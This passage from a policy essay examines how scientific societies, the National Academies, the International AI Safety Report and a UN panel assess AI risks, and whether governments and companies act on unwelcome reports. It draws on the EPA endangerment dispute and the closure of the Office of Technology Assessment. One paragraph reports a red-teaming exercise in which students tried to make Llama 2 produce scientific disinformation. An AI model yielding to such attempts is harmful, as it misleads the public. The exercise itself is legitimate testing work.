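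The academies do not give a start date. The reference list shows that the authors were consulting online sources by 17 April, and the academies' news release (Galvin, 2026, *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*) is dated 24 June, so the work took at least about ten weeks. It may have taken considerably longer, because the project's code contains the number 25, which seems to stand for the year the academies opened it.

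The three authors were Nadya Bliss, who runs a national security institute at Arizona State University; Paul England, who had recently retired from Microsoft Research; and Giovanni Vigna, a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Vigna also leads a group at Broadcom that works on preventing cyberattacks. Broadcom sells security products, and the authors concluded that organisations should adopt AI-enabled defences, but they declared no competing interests. Their published biographies mention Vigna's job at Broadcom, so readers can take it into account, but a stricter body would have listed it as a competing interest.

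The project's terms provided for expert input and technical literature, but not for testing models. Its cited sources on Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were company announcements, press reports and published benchmarks.

They concluded that AI would probably help attackers more in the near term and could help defenders more later. Attackers need only one way in, and they can use AI to speed up work such as finding flaws and writing deceptive messages. Defenders' work is harder to speed up because they have to check alerts, coordinate several teams and install fixes without breaking anything.

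Invented figures show how this could change. Suppose a company has 1,000 computers, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can find and use. If the flaws are independent, the chance that the attacker finds at least one way in is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63 per cent

If AI doubles the number of flaws an attacker can find, the chance rises to 86 per cent. If the company then uses AI to find and repair 95 per cent of those flaws first, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. Defenders gain the long-term advantage only if they make the repairs, so much of the paper's emphasis is on investment and incentives.

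They could not say how large the attackers' advantage was or how long it would last. In their view, there was no widely accepted way to measure how well AI performs cyber tasks or how that ability changes over time. Unlike the beam weapons study, the consultation doesn't put a size on its finding, which makes it hard to show later that the finding was right or wrong.

The terms also ruled out formal findings, conclusions, recommendations and policy advice, but the authors came close to giving all of these. They wrote that the general standard of cybersecurity must rise, that new regulation might be warranted in critical sectors, and that acting was "the only viable path". This may be good advice, but officials could fairly ask how much weight the academies want them to give it when it has no formal status.

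### Summaries for governments

The countries that attended the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned the International AI Safety Report. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. According to the report's summary by Bengio and colleagues, 29 nations, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development each nominated an adviser, while the independent experts had full discretion over the content. Physicists had a similar arrangement with government agencies, but this report's sponsors are many governments with different interests, which makes it harder for any one of them to steer the result.

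The report synthesises existing evidence and makes no specific policy recommendations (Australian Government, *International AI safety report 2026*, 2025). Its contributors include people who disagree strongly about the risks, such as Geoffrey Hinton and two researchers who see AI as a "normal technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. When such a group agrees on a description of the evidence, readers have good reason to trust it. But the group can only describe what companies and evaluators have published.

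The UN panel is newer and larger in scope. According to Leila Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, the General Assembly created it in August 2025, and its 40 members began three-year terms on 12 February 2026. They come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, and will report every year. UN India's *AI explained* describes the panel's role as scientific, not regulatory, with members serving in a personal capacity.

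The panel had its preliminary report ready for a UN meeting on AI governance that opened in Geneva on 6 July, less than five months after the members' terms began. According to *AI explained*, a summary from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), the panel found that the companies developing AI carry out many of the safety assessments themselves, and that stronger independent evaluation is needed.

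The UN panel is not well placed to supply that evaluation. The General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are all American companies, so the panel could expect no help from their government and would depend on the companies' goodwill for confidential evidence.

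Some people also worked on more than one of these projects. At least four members of AAAI's panel, including Stuart Russell and Thomas Dietterich, contributed to the 2026 Safety Report, and Bengio helped with AAAI's chapter on AGI. The best specialists receive many invitations, so some overlap is natural. But if two bodies share experts and read the same papers, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently.

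### Other societies

The ACM has mostly published principles and short briefings on AI. In 2023, its technology policy council issued principles for generative AI that set out what developers and governments should do. Its TechBriefs each summarise published research on a topic in a few pages. Both can be useful to legislators, but neither is a study like the one the physicists produced.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has concentrated on ethics guidance and technical standards. One standard, from 2021, defines levels of transparency for autonomous systems, so that an assessor can check how much a system discloses to users or accident investigators. A panel could use such a standard as its criteria, but someone would still have to apply it to a particular model and publish the result.

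The Computing Community Consortium's *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025) drew on discussions with researchers at AAAI's 2025 conference and afterwards. It covers the future of the research field, and its authors presented it as a complement to AAAI's panel.

The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, has published long reports on machine learning and on AI's effects on research. It also came closer than the others to testing a company's product. In October 2023, it and Humane Intelligence had 40 postgraduate students in health and climate science try to get Meta's Llama 2 to produce scientific disinformation. The exercise was small and used a model that anyone could already download, but it showed that a scientific body can recruit people with the right specialist knowledge and have them test a model, which is a large part of what an outside panel would have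 to do.

### Unreleased models and company claims

As far as the public record shows, none of these bodies has tested an unreleased frontier model or judged a named company's claim about one. Government institutes and private evaluators have tested such models.

The cybersecurity consultation came closest to having an obvious opportunity to assess a specific company claim. While it was under way, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos Preview had cyber capabilities it judged too dangerous to release publicly (Rosen and Covino, *After Mythos*). The claim fell within the consultation's subject and affected decisions in Washington. In an ASU News interview, *AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution* (2026), Bliss called Mythos a good example for thinking about how to assess capabilities. She said that Anthropic had limited the release because the capability could be dangerous, and argued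 that limiting releases was not enough without better defences.

Her argument doesn't depend on Anthropic having been right about Mythos, because organisations need better defences if some model will soon have such capabilities. Given their purpose, the authors sensibly left Anthropic's claim unexamined. But an official deciding whether to restrict Mythos needed to know how capable the model was, and the consultation could not help with that.

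### Studies against model releases

By the time the consultation was released, attention had moved on. Two days earlier, on 22 June, NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* (2026) reported that industry discussion was focusing on Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

The ten weeks between Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 give a rough unit for comparing studies with releases. Not every new version is a large advance, so it helps to have a measure of ability as well. According to the Paris Peace Forum (2026), evaluations by national AI institutes found that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could complete on their own was doubling every 4.7 months in early 2026. The estimate in late 2025 had been eight months. At the faster rate, over a study lasting m months, task length grows by a factor of

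2^(m / 4.7)

The table applies this to studies of different lengths, as if each had taken place at the 2026 rate.

| Study | Time taken | Ten-week release intervals | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity consultation | At least 10 weeks | 1 | 1.4 times |
| UN preliminary report | Nearly 5 months | 2 | 2 times |
| AAAI panel | About 9 months | 4 | 4 times |
| APS boost-phase study, 2003 | About 2 years | 10 | 34 times |
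| APS beam weapons study, 1987 | Almost 3½ years | 18 | Over 400 times |

The largest figures should not be taken literally, because nobody knows whether the trend will last that long. A doubling in task length also doesn't mean that the danger has doubled.

Stanford's AI100 study is slower still, with a report every five years. The third came out in November 2026. That schedule suits a history of how society has adopted AI, but a company could release about 26 models between reports.

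Some kinds of findings go out of date faster than others. A score on a hacking test may be out of date in a few weeks. The academies' observation that there is no accepted way to measure cyber capabilities will hold until someone devises one. The APS group's formula for the brightness of a laser weapon remained correct as lasers improved, so readers could put in new numbers themselves. An AI panel could write some of its conclusions the same way, by stating what a model would have to do before a particular danger became serious and then reporting how close current models were.

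### Rapid reports and regular updates

The Safety Report's leaders have published updates between editions because a yearly report could not keep up with AI, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. The first edition came out in January 2025, followed by one update that October and another, the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), on 25 November. The next full edition came out in February 2026.

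A simple calculation shows what updates can achieve. If a report's evidence is already L months old on the day of publication, and a new edition comes out every T months, the evidence is on average

L + T/2

months old when someone reads it. With a two-month delay and a yearly edition, that is eight months, and readers just before the next edition have evidence 14 months old. An update every four months would halve the average to four months and reduce the maximum to six. Shortening the delay helps too, but only by the length of time saved. For an annual report, publishing more often would do more than rushing the final checks.

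Updates keep a report current only if they are regular and cover the same ground. The Safety Report's first update came about nine months after the original, and the second came six weeks later. The second dealt with technical safeguards and risk management, so it could not bring every chapter up to date. Readers may have to compare several documents to find the latest evidence on one risk.

Rapid reports involve less deliberation. The cybersecurity consultation had three authors, while the National Research Council's encryption committee had sixteen members. The smaller group had fewer disagreements to resolve, but it was also less likely to include someone who would object to an assumption the others shared.

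The academies' consultation had almost as many outside reviewers as the beam weapons study, five compared with six. The five were specialists, and a separate coordinator made sure that the authors considered their comments. However, they did not see the final version and were not asked to endorse it, and National Academies staff said the authors alone were responsible for its content. The APS Council, by contrast, vouched for the quality of its society's reports. An official can rely on the consultation as the careful opinion of three experts, though the academies' name on the cover might suggest stronger backing.

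Good checking depends more on whether reviewers have the time and data to repeat the important calculations than on how long the whole report takes. AAAI's panel had about nine months but apparently no outside review. Nine experts reviewed the APS missile defence report of 2022 and still missed a wrong interceptor speed. Repeating the calculations is easier for a short update, where only a few numbers are new, provided that an earlier, slower report has already settled the methods.

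Regular updates also make it easier to correct mistakes. A group that publishes every few months can correct an error in its next issue, whereas the APS needed more than two years. Readers who find an error also know where to send it. But the same people keep returning to their own earlier judgements and may be slow to abandon them. Replacing a third of the members each year would reduce that risk without losing everyone who knows the methods.

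Bliss told ASU News that longer studies had a place, but that AI was spreading so widely that rapid assessments should be continuous. The Needleman fund pays for a standing programme at the academies, so they would not have to find a new sponsor for each assessment.

Neither remedy gives a panel new evidence, because even a quick update only summarizes published research. Original testing need not be slow. METR's October investigation at Anthropic, which used confidential company data, took little longer than the shortest time the cybersecurity consultation could have taken.

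## Would governments and companies act on an unwelcome report?

A panel could report quickly and accurately and still change nothing, because officials and executives are free to ignore it. Researchers have tried to explain why some scientific assessments influence decisions and others don't, mostly by studying environmental questions.

### What makes people use an assessment

*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) compared four fields: water management on the US Great Plains, El Niño forecasting, crop research and North Atlantic fisheries. It concluded that information affects decisions only if its potential users see it as relevant, credible and fair. Information is relevant if it bears on a choice they face and arrives in time, and credible if it is technically sound and comes from sources they trust. It is fair if the process that produced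 it was unbiased and took their interests and views into account.

A serious failure on any one of these can make a report ineffective. Governments that had signed the UN biodiversity treaty largely ignored a huge scientific assessment of biodiversity because it answered questions they weren't asking. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, developing countries doubted its fairness because so few of their scientists took part.

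Improving a report in one respect can weaken it in another. If officials help choose the question, the answer is more likely to be useful to them, but critics may suspect that politics shaped it. Keeping officials out protects the report's credibility but makes it more likely that nobody will need it. Adding members from every side can make the process fairer but can also make a sharp question vague.

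Local managers in southwest Nebraska found a way around this problem. Farmers and state officials chose the questions for a computer model of their shrinking aquifer, such as what a cap on pumping would do. Federal and university scientists built the model and had it peer-reviewed. A water district manager and a county farm adviser carried messages between the two groups. Parts of Texas had no such go-betweens, and managers there who wanted to limit pumping lacked the evidence to persuade farmers.

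However, the Nebraskans all depended on the same water and wanted to know how long it would last. AI companies, their critics and the White House have no such shared interest. Credibility is also hard to measure separately from success, since people may call a report credible because they have already decided to act on it.

*Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments* (Clark, Mitchell and Cash, 2006) describes two views of how officials use information. In one, officials compare their options carefully and welcome information that helps them choose. In the other, they are short of time and settle for whatever is good enough, and policy changes when a problem and a ready-made solution happen to coincide. The reactor studies fit the second view better. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did little with the Lewis panel's advice until the accident at Three Mile Island.

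### Two reports on greenhouse gases

A recent American dispute shows what can happen when a scientific body contradicts a government that has already decided what to do. In 2009, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This "endangerment finding" was the legal basis for limits on car emissions. In July 2025, under President Trump, the EPA proposed to rescind it, relying partly on a new Energy Department report. The National Academies responded with their own report.

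| | Energy Department report | National Academies report |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Five | Sixteen |
| Who chose them | Energy Secretary Chris Wright | The academies |
| Published | July 2025 | 17 September 2025 |
| Main conclusion | Warming seems to do less economic damage than people commonly believe | The evidence of harm is stronger than in 2009 |
| Who wanted it | The administration | No government agency had asked for it |

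The American Meteorological Society (AMS), which represents weather and climate scientists, replied first. In a statement of 28 August, it listed five flaws in the Energy Department's report: the report covered too few fields, had too few experts in each, drew on an unrepresentative group, used evidence selectively and generalised from that selection (American Meteorological Society, 2025). For example, the report emphasised that carbon dioxide helps plants to grow but neglected other effects on living things, and it apparently had no biologist among its authors.

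The society left point-by-point rebuttals to others, so much of its case concerned who had written the report and how. Such objections give reason to doubt the report's conclusions but don't show that they are wrong. Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp led a line-by-line critique with contributions from more than 85 scientists.

Judith Curry, one of the five authors, responded to the AMS with the same kind of criticism. In *DOE Climate Assessment Report* (Curry, 2025), she remarked that readers would not recognise anyone on the society's executive committee as a climate scientist. According to *National Academies Report Affirms Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (Zhang, 2025), she also pointed out that the society's own standards call for assessments to include the full range of defensible views. This requirement supports including dissenters on a larger panel but does little to justify a panel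 made up only of dissenters.

The academies finished their report in about six weeks. They paid for it from two of their own endowments and published it five days before the EPA stopped taking comments. The timing mattered because the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to disclose the academies' findings when it makes rules, as E&E News' *DOE climate report could create problems for EPA* explains. The Energy Department's group had no such standing. The academies also tried to look fair. E&E News' *National Academies clap back at Trump team on climate* notes that several committee members had worked in the fossil fuel industry.

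The report was relevant and came from a credible source, by the standards of Cash and colleagues. But the academies had made it relevant by moving fast, using private money and not waiting for an invitation, and opponents later cited all three in calling the process unfair.

### What the administration decided

The EPA repealed the finding anyway in February 2026. *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* (Guillén and Chemnick, 2026) reports that the EPA dropped its attack on the science. The agency said in a footnote that it was not relying on the Energy Department's report "in light of concerns raised by some commenters". It now described the repeal as a question of legal interpretation, which was outside the academies' field.

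The academies' report may therefore have changed the government's reasons but not its decision. Even its effect on the reasons is uncertain, because a federal judge had declared on 30 January that the Energy Department's group violated a law requiring advisory committees to be balanced and to meet in public, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. That ruling alone was a strong reason to stop citing the group's work.

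The legal argument, which had been the EPA's main one from the start, could also have a more lasting effect. A later administration could reverse a scientific judgement, but if the courts agree that the Clean Air Act doesn't cover greenhouse gases, no later administration can use the Act to regulate them.

Unfavourable figures from inside the government made no difference either. Trump announced that the repeal would save $1.3 trillion, but the EPA's own main analysis put its costs at almost $1.5 trillion, not counting damage to the climate or health.

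The academies' report could still matter in court, where twenty-four states have sued to overturn the repeal. *Eliminating the Foundation* (Kranz, Jenks and Dewey, 2026) points out that the EPA's case still depends on the scientific conclusion that emissions from new vehicles are too small to matter.

### The inquiry into the academies

Two weeks before the academies published their study, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, opened an inquiry into their decision to do it. A year later, Comer (2026) wrote that nearly 1,500 pages of the academies' records suggested a biased review.

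Some of those records are awkward for the academies. A staff funding request listed "the Courts" among the intended audiences. Marcia McNutt, then president of the National Academy of Sciences, had told a donor that the EPA's position relied on "a very biased report from a handful of climate deniers". The academies kept one scientist off the committee because of possible bias, then chose that scientist to review the committee's work.

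Comer's other evidence is weaker. He accused the academies of deciding the result in advance, quoting their statement that the evidence of harm was "beyond scientific dispute". But according to his own footnote, those words come from the press release for the finished report, which would naturally state the academies' conclusion. McNutt's email gives an opinion of a rival report, but sixteen other people assessed the evidence. Comer's eight-page letter doesn't identify a scientific error in what they wrote.

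Comer also demanded the minutes of closed meetings and the staff's private discussions of members' conflicts of interest, and threatened to compel the academies to hand them over. The academies had refused, partly on free speech grounds. A society that assessed AI should expect similar demands, and should write its emails on the assumption that it may have to hand them over.

Critics had a better case against a new chapter on climate science in a manual on scientific evidence for federal judges, which the academies had helped to produce. Roger Pielke Jr., a policy scholar, compared the chapter with earlier publications. He says in *“Behind the Scenes” at the National Academies* (2026) that more than 40 per cent of its sections on linking extreme weather to climate change came from a 2020 article, copied or lightly reworded. The article's lead author works with a law firm that is suing fossil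 fuel companies. The chapter's named authors have rejected accusations of bias.

The judiciary's education arm withdrew the chapter early in 2026 after Republican attorneys general complained. In July, Trump told officials to consider cutting the academies off from federal money (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Proposes Defunding National Academies*). Within three weeks, the academies had removed the chapter from their own website and announced a review of how they had produced it (Clark, 2026, *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process*). The AMS had written in its statement that a scientific body's errors in one field damage its standing in all the others, and this seems to have happened here.

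The dates and figures do not clearly show that the academies' financial troubles were punishment for the greenhouse gas report. Zhang (2026), in *Report Shows National Academies Spending Drop as Trump Threatens Funding*, reports that the academies lost more than 50 federal contracts and cut their staff from 1,200 to 1,000. Most of this happened in 2025, before Trump's threat and during wider cuts to science. The academies spent 10 per cent more of the Energy Department's money that year, even though they had just contradicted its report. Randy Schekman, who chairs one of their studies, said that the leaders had tried to keep a low profile and that this "did nothing to limit the attacks".

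### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress also stopped funding a technical adviser of its own, the Office of Technology Assessment, which had doubted the Star Wars software in 1988. The office closed in September 1995.

One explanation for the office's closure is that it cost about $22 million a year, and Republicans had won both houses in 1994 after promising to cut Congress's own spending. Another is that its reports were too slow, as many took more than a year. Critics also said that Congress could get similar advice elsewhere. Some of the office's admirers suspect a third reason, that Republicans had not forgiven it for its work on missile defence.

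The budget explanation for the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) has the most support. Congress also cut its auditing agency, the General Accounting Office, by about a quarter over two years. Seven years had passed since OTA's Star Wars report, and a Republican, Amo Houghton, led the effort to save OTA. The House voted to keep it in June 1995, before Congress closed it in the final budget. Some members may still have voted against it because of old resentments.

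The political scientist Bruce Bimber, in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), attributes the Office of Technology Assessment's earlier survival to its careful neutrality. Neutrality gave neither party much reason to attack the office, but it also gave few legislators a reason to fight hard for it when Congress needed something to cut. Congress can't abolish the ACM or the APS, but a society that publishes balanced reports may have just as few defenders.

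### Washington in late 2026

Trump's position on AI shifted during the autumn. On 14 September the president called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but said "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

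This administration would probably not act on an alarming report that called for a broad licensing law. It might act on a narrower finding, for example that a particular model could break into hospital networks. In June it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, so it will act against a company when it sees a threat to security.

Outsiders don't know what the administration counts as a threat, because it has refused to release details of its framework for testing models. A panel can't easily write a relevant report without knowing which results would lead officials to delay a model's release. It could ask officials in private, but it would then have to explain those conversations to readers who distrust the administration.

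### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union has the clearest formal route from a report to government action. Under its AI Act, the Commission's scientific panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission can then investigate the model, but it doesn't have to. A society can't issue an alert, but it could send its findings to the panel's members.

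Britain has skilled government testers, but they depend on agreements with the companies. A society could give evidence to a parliamentary select committee, whose reports the government normally answers within two months. Ministers therefore find it hard to ignore a committee's report completely, though they can still reject it.

China is the hardest to reach from outside. Since 2023 its government has required security assessments for many generative AI services offered to the public. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, China said afterwards that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). But an American society would have no independent way to press its findings on Chinese officials. Clark and colleagues describe a long-held view among scholars that governments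 distrust scientific information from abroad because they expect other countries to use it for advantage. Including Chinese co-authors would make Chinese officials more receptive to the report, though it might make officials in Washington less so.

### Routes that don't need the White House

In California, an expert report shaped state law without federal help. After vetoing an AI safety bill in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. They published their report in June 2025, and the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, used it to amend a new bill, which Newsom signed that September as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Its disclosure rules are much like those the academics suggested. But Newsom had asked for the advice, so the case is better evidence of how governments treat welcome reports than unwelcome ones.

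In Congress, a report's reception depends heavily on who runs the committees. Republicans on the House Science Committee spent much of 2026 demanding the academies' records. In November its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said in *A New Top Priority for House Democrats?* (Curwood and Doering, 2026) that the committee's agenda in January would include repairing climate science at the EPA. A sympathetic chair can at least make officials respond, as Representative Morris Udall did in the 1970s when he pressed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission over its estimate of reactor risk.

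In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected the EPA's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases and cited a National Research Council report on climate science. The EPA issued its endangerment finding two years later. The Court could reject the refusal because the Clean Air Act required the agency to base its decision on whether the gases were dangerous. No federal law imposes a similar duty for frontier AI.

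Private lawsuits might also force companies to act. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to halt further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings about the danger to humanity. Either side could use a society's report, but panel members might have to testify under cross-examination. This would be much easier if they had kept their calculations and data in good order.

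Insurers can act on a danger long before governments do. In 1918 Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at the insurer Prudential, wrote that American and Canadian life insurers generally refused to cover asbestos workers. US federal limits on workers' exposure came only in 1971. Refusing coverage protected the insurers, but the workers continued to breathe the dust. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI from some policies. A report with a measured failure rate could help insurers price the risk instead of excluding it, and a company that paid higher premiums for a weaker safeguard would have a reason to improve it.

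**Investors.** In 2017, 62 per cent of ExxonMobil's shareholder votes backed a request, which the company opposed, for a report on how limits on global warming would affect the business. ExxonMobil published a report the next year, concluding that it faced little risk, and not much changed. Investors would have less power at some AI companies, such as Meta and Google, where the founders control most of the votes. OpenAI and Anthropic may be easier to influence while they prepare to sell shares to the public, because they must tell buyers about serious risks and could be sued if they leave something out.

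The chemical company DuPont is the best example of a company changing its mind after an unwelcome report. On 4 March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts in chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals suspected of destroying the ozone layer. On 15 March a scientific panel organised by NASA reported that the ozone layer had thinned over much of the northern hemisphere. Nine days later DuPont said it would stop making the chemicals.

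The panel's influence is unusually easy to see because the reversal came so quickly. But governments had already agreed on cuts in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and DuPont was developing substitutes to sell. An AI company told to stop training its best model would have no substitute, and its competitors might keep training theirs.

Employees can press a company to change course. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in 2025. Employees can also defend their managers. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic already think their strongest models are unsafe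 to release, so an alarming report might mainly help them persuade colleagues who can't see the test results.

### If the report is reassuring

A panel might instead find that a feared model was less dangerous than its makers had said. Trump's advisers and companies hoping to release the model would welcome this finding. It would be unwelcome to campaigners for a pause, the plaintiffs in San Francisco and perhaps the employees who had raised the alarm, and they would look closely at who paid for the study and who sat on the panel. The Energy Department's climate report was reassuring and suited the government, but its one-sided panel made it so easy to attack that the government stopped relying on it.

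Officials may also act on a report's reassurance and forget its conditions. In 2012 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering studied fracking, which extracts gas by pumping fluid into rock at high pressure. The societies concluded that companies could manage the risks in Britain if the companies followed good practice and regulators enforced it. Six months later the government let fracking resume. In 2019 it suspended fracking in England again, after a site in Lancashire caused an earthquake of magnitude 2.9.

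The 2012 report had suggested that such earthquakes would be no greater than about magnitude 3, so this one didn't prove it wrong. But people who had heard that fracking was safe didn't expect their houses to shake. An AI panel that estimates one failure in a million uses should therefore state how many failures to expect in a year and how bad the worst might be.
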